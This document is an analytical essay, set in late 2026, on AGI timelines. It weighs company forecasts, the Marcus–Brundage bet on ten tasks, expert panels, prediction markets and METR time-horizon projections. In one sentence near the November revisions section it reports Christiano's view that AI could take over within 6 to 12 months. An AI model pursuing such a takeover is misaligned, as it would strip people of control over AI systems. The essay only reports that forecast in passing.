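Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, has been more cautious. In January 2025 he said that AGI was probably three to five years away, or between 2028 and 2030. At the World Economic Forum a year later, he stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. His definition requires all human cognitive abilities, so a Google model could automate most AI research without meeting it. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Hassabis, Altman and Elon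 Musk all agreed, after Amodei's September essay, that AI development should slow down. If they act on that, all of these dates could move later for reasons unrelated to how hard AGI is to build.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Anthropic has an obvious reason to say that powerful AI is near. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's securities filing as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that Anthropic will lose to rivals without it. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says the company is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety could fall behind. Even a call for restraint can help the company. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay.

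But people who have quit their jobs also believe the technology is close. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) describes two researchers who left Anthropic over safety, one of whom wrote that humanity may not survive the transition to superintelligence. They had much less reason to exaggerate than a company selling shares. So the belief is probably sincere, though researchers who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join Anthropic.

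Sincere insiders can still be wrong about dates. OpenAI had comparable inside knowledge in 2025, yet it aimed to build a less capable system a year later than Anthropic expected powerful AI. Amodei's forecast for AI-written code was too early, even though Anthropic could measure the current share every day. Inside knowledge has been more useful for describing what is already happening, as the companies' early reports of faster research showed. A company's report that its research is accelerating deserves more weight than its two-year forecast for that research, especially if an outside evaluator has seen the data.

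## The Marcus–Brundage bet and the case against AGI by 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed in advance on how to test their opposing views of AI, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI did not specify what would prove their dates wrong. On 30 December 2024 Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of generative AI, made a bet with Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, which both men agreed would be strong evidence of general intelligence. AI has probably managed two so far, and Marcus remains the favourite, largely because two of the other tasks require it to produce great art.

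### The terms

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage set unequal stakes. If AI can do eight tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Each also promised to donate his own stake to a charity of his choice if he wins, so the winner directs all $22,000. Because Brundage supplies $20,000 of that, the bet is worth taking for him only if his chance of winning is at least 20/22, or 91%.

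The odds don't show that Marcus was similarly confident, because he needed only a 9% chance of winning for the bet to be worth accepting. The post warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Other forecasters were much less confident than Brundage, and 54 of them gave him a 17% chance of winning on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

A panel that both men accept will decide the bet, and may take months to do so. It will judge whether AI could have done each task by the deadline at a modest cost, which the post suggests could be $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count as passed even if nobody has had an AI attempt it. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen,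 so that the result would not depend on robot hardware.

### The ten tasks in December 2026

The last column is an estimate from the evidence so far.

| Task | What it mainly tests | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it | Reliability | Close |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Reliability | Probably met |
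| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without inventing facts | Reliability and some artistic merit | Close |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Speed of learning | Unmet |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Reliability | Close |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Reliability | Unmet |
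| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Artistic merit | A matter of taste, but not yet near |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Artistic merit | A matter of taste, but not yet near |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Originality | Close |
| 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Reliability | Met in substance |

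Marcus (2026) himself gave a lower count on 2 September 2026, writing in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that "approximately zero" of the tasks had been solved.

The evidence is best for the tenth task, rewriting a proof in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the first complete one, took 11 days and far less than ten person-weeks of human effort. In October the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, completed the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

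The bet's own test uses easier proofs, but the AI must formalize those in all 20 papers to pass. The papers come from different areas of mathematics and rely on results that formal libraries already contain or nearly contain. A system that succeeds with 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time (0.95^20), and it would need to succeed with about 97% to have an even chance. Errors in the papers would make the test harder, because the AI would have to repair them first.

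The film and novel tasks have no agreed standard for passing. Novels are easier than films because a model can have access to the whole text while it answers. AI is close on legal briefs because a program can check whether a cited case exists, though it's harder to check that the case supports the argument. Similar checks would help with obituaries, but not with their style. In late November, thezvi's *AI #196* still called AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

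That is a bigger problem for the books and screenplays. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviewing predictions for 2026 thought AI could probably already turn a one-paragraph prompt into a simple story game as good as the trashiest ones on sale. Pulitzer-level writing is far better than that, and the bet requires both fiction and non-fiction.

AI may be able to complete the video-game task by the deadline. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the Steam store during 2027. His prediction deserves some weight because he is generally cautious, and his median date for full automation is 2040. But an AI could beat a game after weeks of practice and still fail a task that allows it only minutes or hours.

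AI is further from writing bug-free code than the amount of code it writes suggests. To have an even chance of writing 10,000 lines without a bug, a system can make only about one mistake per 14,000 lines. For a 90% chance, it can make only about one per 95,000. In January Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, was still finding "subtle conceptual errors" in AI-written code, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*.

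A program can't check code against a customer's plain-language description because the description is too vague. Length isn't the obstacle, since a proof-checker can catch any invalid step even in a very long proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and that independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm every step of its 17 million lines of Lean.

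The Riemann proof also comes close to the ninth task, but it doesn't meet the condition of little or no human help. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that AI could have done it alone. Alpöge's letter, reproduced by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, partly supports Marcus's view. Alpöge writes that he had found a simpler problem in which two very different ideas worked together, and that he steered Claude to the equivalent setting for the actual problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

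Marcus is less convincing when he plays down the result. He wrote that the proof was 250,000 pages long and that he had heard of no new techniques in it. But the letter describes new ideas, and thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean code by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines.

OpenAI's models produced their October results with much less help, mostly from a single prompt, so those results come closer to meeting the condition. The judges would still have to decide whether any result is paradigm-shifting and whether mathematics counts as science. thezvi's *AI #191* cites a staff survey in which 58% of Anthropic's employees expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027.

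If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks. If he had an independent 90% chance on each, he would get all eight only 43% of the time. To reach the 91% that his stake implies, he would need almost 99% on each. The tasks are not independent, since a more reliable model would be more likely to pass most of them. Still, one strict ruling on a film summary or a line of code could lose him the bet even if AI had done nearly everything the two men meant by general intelligence.

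### Unfamiliar problems

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. Benchmarks consist largely of well-known tasks, and developers can often game them, whereas general intelligence originally meant coping with new situations.

Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave an example in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had written nanochat, an 8,000-line program that builds a small version of ChatGPT. It trains a model on eight chips, which have to combine their results after each step. Karpathy had written his own routine for this, but the coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard one because that method was so common in their training data.

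Karpathy concluded that models were bad at code nobody had written before. AI research consists largely of writing such code, so he doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development the way *AI 2027* describes.

This objection weakened within weeks. According to The Decoder, Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that in February he still thought agents needed people for direction, judgement and taste. The remaining weakness is choosing what to build. The models also failed at this when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method.

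The Riemann proof reopened the argument about how far such abilities carry over to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Marcus replies that the proof relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years, and that medicine and business have nothing comparable.

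Marcus and Yudkowsky may both be right. Much of AI research has quick tests, such as whether a new method lowers a model's loss, so Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to expect early automation of that work. There are few such tests for managing a hospital or advising a client. If Marcus is right about that kind of work, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 without AGI, at least until that researcher found a better way to train AI for everything else.

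### Learning on the job

In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of driving data and still no car that can drive itself everywhere. Critics answered that the teenager also has 17 years' experience of the world, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Driving is outside the bet and most definitions of AGI, but an office job also requires a newcomer to learn quickly from a few examples.

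Current models learn in two very different ways. Training changes their parameters, which hold what Karpathy calls a hazy recollection of everything they have read. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed, and a model can take in something new only as text in its context window, which works like short-term memory. Patel calculated that a version of Meta's Llama 3 stored about 0.07 bits for each token in its training data but 320 kilobytes for each token in the window, roughly 35 million times as much. When a job ends, the model loses what it learned in the window unless someone saves it.

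An AI that can't build up experience is always in the position of a new contractor. The contractors who repaired METR's software took many times as long as its own staff, which gives an idea of how much this limitation slows an AI down.

One answer is to let the model keep notes. Karpathy suggested a large scratchpad that a model would edit as it worked, though in October 2025 he saw no real equivalent. Since then, agents have worked on single projects for many days, so they can at least build on their earlier output. Notes work less well for things employees seldom write down, such as which client dislikes surprises.

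Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* that AI outside mathematics lacked context and know-how rather than raw intelligence. Wang means this optimistically, but people learn context and know-how on the job. The problem may be nearly solved if companies can write these down, but if AI needs a new way of learning, we can't predict from existing trends when that will arrive. Karpathy's estimate of a decade was also a guess, based on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions fail.

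### From demonstration to product

Self-driving cars made Karpathy wary of demonstrations. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986, and around 2014 he took a faultless ride in an early Waymo car. More than a decade later, he still considered self-driving unfinished. He attributes this to a "march of nines," in which each added nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work as the first.

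METR's formula for time horizons leads to almost the same rule. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours. If its 80% horizon is one-fifth of that, the same curve gives these lengths:

| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 47 seconds |

After 90% reliability, each additional nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about four doublings of task length, or 16 months if task length doubles every four months. If models can do three-hour tasks at 90% reliability today, they would reach 99.9% on those tasks in the summer of 2029. METR's tasks are too few and too imperfect to measure such high success rates, so the bottom rows are only projections of the curve.

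Patel objected that self-driving was slow partly because cars had to learn basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. He added that another copy of a model is far cheaper than another car. Karpathy agreed that digital work can change much faster than anything physical, but he thought software bugs could do as much harm as crashes, for example by exposing millions of people's personal data.

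How much this delays AGI depends on how much harm a mistake does. A failed experiment at an AI company wastes some computing power, and the next one may work, so AI could take over much of the research even if it were only 90% reliable. Legal work requires higher reliability, because a lawyer who made up one in ten of the cases they cited would soon lose their job.

### The sceptics in late 2026

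In one sense, Karpathy has changed sides. *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he joined Anthropic in May to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. In October he wrote that AI could do in weeks work that would have taken years for some of the most experienced professionals. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him as saying that a small group feels "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", while most professionals see only a modest benefit. He was describing highly technical work, so these remarks don't directly replace his ten-year estimate for AGI, but they remove much of the evidence he gave for it.

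Erdil has changed his view less, though he now gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Marcus has hardly changed his. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (October 2026) allowed that the new system could be either a real step towards AGI or a clever trick that works only where a computer can check the answers. After the Riemann proof, he favoured the second view and compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov.

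His dated predictions have done better than his critics usually admit:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| April 2024: AI will not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Right |
| For 2025: no single system will do more than four of the bet's ten tasks | Right |
| 2024: checkable answers will help AI more in mathematics than in other fields | Mostly right, though programming gained a great deal too |
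| Reported in 2026: the gains from more data and computing power have begun to fade | Wrong about 2026 |

Marcus offered the first of these bets in reply to Elon Musk. Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* describes an investor's offer to raise the $1 million bet tenfold. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Musk's forecast "mostly false". In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered another million-dollar bet, and Musk again did not respond.

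The prediction about the ten tasks was correct even on a generous count. At the end of 2025, AI could not pass the tests for games, code, proofs, great writing or great discoveries, which left at most four tasks it could have passed.

R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* makes the claim about fading gains. The claim fairly described OpenAI's pretraining record until early 2026, but progress has been much faster since then, which OpenAI attributes partly to computing power.

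Marcus's clearest successes are predictions that something would not happen within a year or two, and they are weak evidence of how fast AI was improving in the meantime. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The main exception was company leaders, whose six-month forecasts typically took six to 18 months to come true. If Anthropic's two-year forecast of March 2025 also took one to three times as long as predicted, powerful AI would arrive between March 2027 and March 2031.

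## Expert panels, prediction markets and individual forecasters

In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel expected AGI in about 2050. In November, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2028. Different definitions can't explain that gap, because the panel gave a later date for an easier milestone. Definitions do explain much of the spread among other researchers' forecasts, which range from AGI already existing to full automation arriving only near the end of the century. Panels have usually underestimated AI on questions that have since been resolved, which is a reason to think 2050 is too late.

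### How many forecasts become one number

A panel's organisers choose the members, ask them all the same questions and report the median answer. The result depends on who agrees to take part. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 email addresses and 10% replied. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of researchers may be biased in the other direction by including too many people who are optimistic about their field.

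Anyone can forecast on a platform such as Metaculus. Users assign probabilities to a range of dates, and the site combines their forecasts and scores each user once the answer is known. But Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) could stay open until December 2199. If the answer comes late, few users can expect to see their score, so they have little reason to update old forecasts.

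In a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can buy and push the price up. This works badly for distant events because traders have to wait for their money. Someone who is certain that AGI is more than five years away could pay 95 cents for a five-year "no" contract and make 5 cents, but that is only about 1% a year, less than many savings accounts pay. The price of "yes" can therefore stay at 5 cents even if no trader expects AGI within five years. For a deadline at the end of 2027 the wait is much shorter, and at 4% interest the distortion is only about 4 cents. Traders who expect AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, also have little reason to bet on it because they would have little use for the winnings.

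Markets and platforms need rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accuses them of constantly gaming those rules. Metaculus uses a checklist for AGI. *Forecasting AGI* describes an older question on the market site Manifold that requires AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. A checklist is easier to judge, but a system might pass it without being AGI. With the looser definition, traders also have to guess how the judge will interpret it.

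### The forecasts by definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

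The organisers asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate answers.

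The forecast is also about a vote, which may come some time after the event. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the organisers confused the two in an earlier question. They asked what percentage of panelists would describe progress as "rapid" in 2030, but reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Panelists could all have expected a quarter of the panel to vote "rapid" and still considered a rapid outcome almost impossible. The next wave, covered in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), did not update the AGI date. The median expert in that wave gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050.

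Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner. A copy of the AGI question that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows a date of September 2032, based on about 1,800 forecasters. To count as AGI, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it through text, images and audio. It must also pass several other tests, including assembling a model car, so the date depends partly on progress in robotics. In a 2025 snapshot, when the median date was July 2032, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 28 November 2027. They also forecast when a "weakly general" AI will pass an easier set of tests that don't require a robot. Their date for this was April 2028 in another Longterm Wiki copy, saved no later than April 2026.

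AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 people, who gave unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the first survey, in 2016, the 50% date was 2061. According to Portfolio, it had moved to 2042 by December 2024.

At the other extreme, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers. In October 2026, 22% of them said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Their definition required only that a system perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including some it had not been trained for.

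| What has to arrive | Who made the forecast, and when | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 103 researchers, October 2026 | 3–5 years away |
| "Weakly general" AI that passes an easy set of tests | 1,700 Metaculus users, by April 2026 | April 2028 |
| General AI that passes a harder set, with a robot | 1,800 Metaculus users, March 2026 | September 2032 |
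| Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| The same | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Every task better and more cheaply than humans | 421 AI Digest forecasters, around the start of 2025 | 2030 |
| The same | Published researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Every occupation can be automated | Published researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |
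| SAR | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 |
| TED-AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Around the start of 2028 |

### Definitions or disagreement?

Two comparisons in the table suggest that the choice of milestone affects the date more than the choice of forecasters. In the December 2024 survey, published researchers gave 2042 for the every-task milestone and 2098 for the every-occupation milestone, a difference of 56 years. The AI Digest's forecasters gave 2030 for the every-task milestone, 12 years earlier than the researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes these forecasters as mostly junior people in AI who follow the subject closely.

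Measured in years, wording accounts for more than four-fifths of the combined difference. Ratios are a fairer measure, because a ten-year error matters much more for a date in 2030 than for one near 2100. Counted from the end of 2024, the three waits are about 6, 18 and 74 years. Changing the people tripled the wait and changing the wording quadrupled it, so by this measure wording accounts for a little over half of the difference.

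Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so difficulty doesn't explain all of the wording effect. AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap. People may answer differently when they picture whole occupations disappearing.

Forecasts may not be comparable even when their questions use identical wording. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria but shows 2036, four years later than Metaculus. Manifold reports an average, which a few very late dates can pull past the median. Its market also had only 23 traders, using play money.

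Different definitions explain only part of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. A TED-AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it would easily meet LEAP's standard of performance. LEAP adds commercial release, a cost limit and a vote, which might take a few years but hardly two decades. The AI Futures Project also had six more months of evidence. The rest of the gap is disagreement about how fast AI will improve and how soon good test results will turn into useful work.

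A single median forecast doesn't show how much LEAP's experts disagree with each other or how uncertain each of them is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each of these accounted for about half the variation in the experts' forecasts.

### Which way the panels were wrong

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first results. On four questions about AI's scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. The participants expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

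The table begins with the tournament's most surprising result and continues with later surveys. The later record is more mixed, but most of the large errors were also underestimates:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Year AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |
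| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest forecasters: 40% | 40.7% |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | AI Digest forecasters: 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | AI Digest forecasters: 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest forecasters: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

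Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI Digest's forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Metaculus users made a similar mistake. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions about AI and found that users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and publications. About 70% of their forecasts were better than a forecast that assumed complete ignorance, but they were much less accurate than forecasts on the site's other numerical questions.

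LEAP's spring answers suggest that panels may be slow to update because they extrapolate from older trends. METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling every seven months, which matches METR's original trend, but horizons had been growing faster since 2024. Three days before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

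The same panel expected an AI model to first reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. At the pace the panel's experts had just forecast for 2026, a model would reach it in September 2027. The experts may have expected progress to slow down, but more likely many of them didn't compare the two answers. If the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons holds, GPT-6 Astra had already reached eight hours at 80% success by November 2026.

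Individuals in the 2022 tournament were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. That favours forecasts based on METR's chart over expert intuition, at least for the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about AGI itself, because a forecaster can expect high benchmark scores soon and still think the scores are poor evidence of how well AI can do real work. Among the AI Digest's forecasters, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than the others. Forecasters' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was also unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risks.

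Prominent individuals tend to err in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. The other four all expected too much too soon, including the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The correct prediction was Eliezer Yudkowsky's, that AI would win a mathematics gold medal by 2025, on which he had bet against the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Bold claims get more attention, so these five predictions are a poor guide to forecasters in general.

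AI may become a better forecaster than any of these groups. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI systems already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But experts thought these systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and most careful AGI forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development.

### The November revisions

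All the panel, platform and survey figures above predate METR's report on Anthropic. After it came out, other well-known forecasters joined the AI Futures Project in moving their dates earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"*.

thezvi also discusses new forecasts by Christiano and by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and considers the general move towards earlier dates justified. Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

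Mowshowitz is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. But he would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He and the AI Futures Project therefore differ by about a year, far less than either differs from LEAP.

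These revisions look like several pieces of evidence for early AGI, but they share one main source. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Five forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3 they would be worth 2.3. The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably high. If Anthropic's progress was really only 1.3 times as fast as before, all of these people moved too far for the same reason. They also belong to overlapping circles, and METR itself began as part of a research centre that Christiano founded.

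If Mowshowitz is right that forecasters should have believed the companies' own reports of faster research earlier, the revisions are even weaker as separate evidence. The jump in November would then reflect when people accepted the evidence, not a sudden change in AI.

The revisions provide a check on METR's reasoning. People with different starting views read the report, looked for mistakes and still moved in the same direction, so METR is less likely to have made an obvious error. But these readers couldn't check for mistakes in data that Anthropic redacted. A separate measurement at another company, such as OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, adds more evidence than a revision by another forecaster who has read the same report.

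### "AGI 2027."

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine new ones, including one that reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

The report's own rule requires a prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. This one has at most a deadline. Under the definition in the Cybernews survey, 22% of the researchers would have called the prediction correct in the month it was published. Under LEAP's definition, the median expert gives it only about a 20% chance of coming true by 2039. The grading date is also unclear. If the next edition also appears in October, it will have to grade the prediction before 2027 is over.

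Another of the nine is much better. In it, an autonomous AI team sets its own agenda and beats human-led model research given equal time and computing power. It still needs a way to measure which team won, but it specifies the competitors and the conditions. It also tests the skill that separates current AI from a SAR.

Even predictions with more detail can be hard to grade. Of the ten from 2025, the authors counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The score is 45% with half credit for partly right answers, but it would be 20% with no credit and 70% with full credit. One of the five partly right predictions was that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries, but experts did not broadly agree that they were significant.

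State of AI Report grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of the "partly right" category. Its 69 predictions since 2018 score 57% overall, with half credit for those graded partly right. The misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which did happen, but later than predicted.

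A gradable version of "AGI 2027" could use LEAP's definition of AGI, with its panelists as judges. The prediction would be that by 31 December 2027, most LEAP panelists will agree that a commercially available AI system meets that definition. An unreleased model would not count, so someone who expects a company to build AGI in 2027 and keep it secret would need a different prediction.

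## GPT-4's year in first place and how long leaders have lasted since

In spring 2023, a senior Google engineer wrote in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting protection from competitors. Anthropic, by contrast, told investors that spring that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." Since early 2024, the typical leading model has kept first place for about seven weeks. But OpenAI held first place for most of the time up to mid-2026, because it often replaced its own leading model or soon retook the lead.

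The newsletter SemiAnalysis published the leaked memo as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), and Fortune (2023) named its author as Luke Sernau. Sernau expected free, openly shared models to win. Hobbyists were adapting LLaMA, a model leaked from Meta, for about $100 by training a small set of extra parameters instead of the whole model. Sernau argued that these cheap improvements would accumulate faster than a company could retrain a giant model, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

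Anthropic made its forecast in a fundraising document quoted in AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). The company wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion on a single model ten times as powerful as any at the time. It thought such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy.

Gary Marcus made a third prediction, for 2024. He expected many models as good as GPT-4 and little lasting advantage for anyone.

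### Why rivals needed a year to match GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 was still very limited by current standards. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes the tests that separated strong models from weak ones in those years as simple multiple-choice questions, word problems and single-function programming exercises.

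GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scores 119.4, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, from that December, scores 116.7. The frontier was rising by about 8 points a year, so Claude 2's deficit of 6.5 points equalled about ten months of progress. At that pace, a rival would have matched GPT-4 around May 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 slightly sooner, on 29 February, with a score of 126.9.

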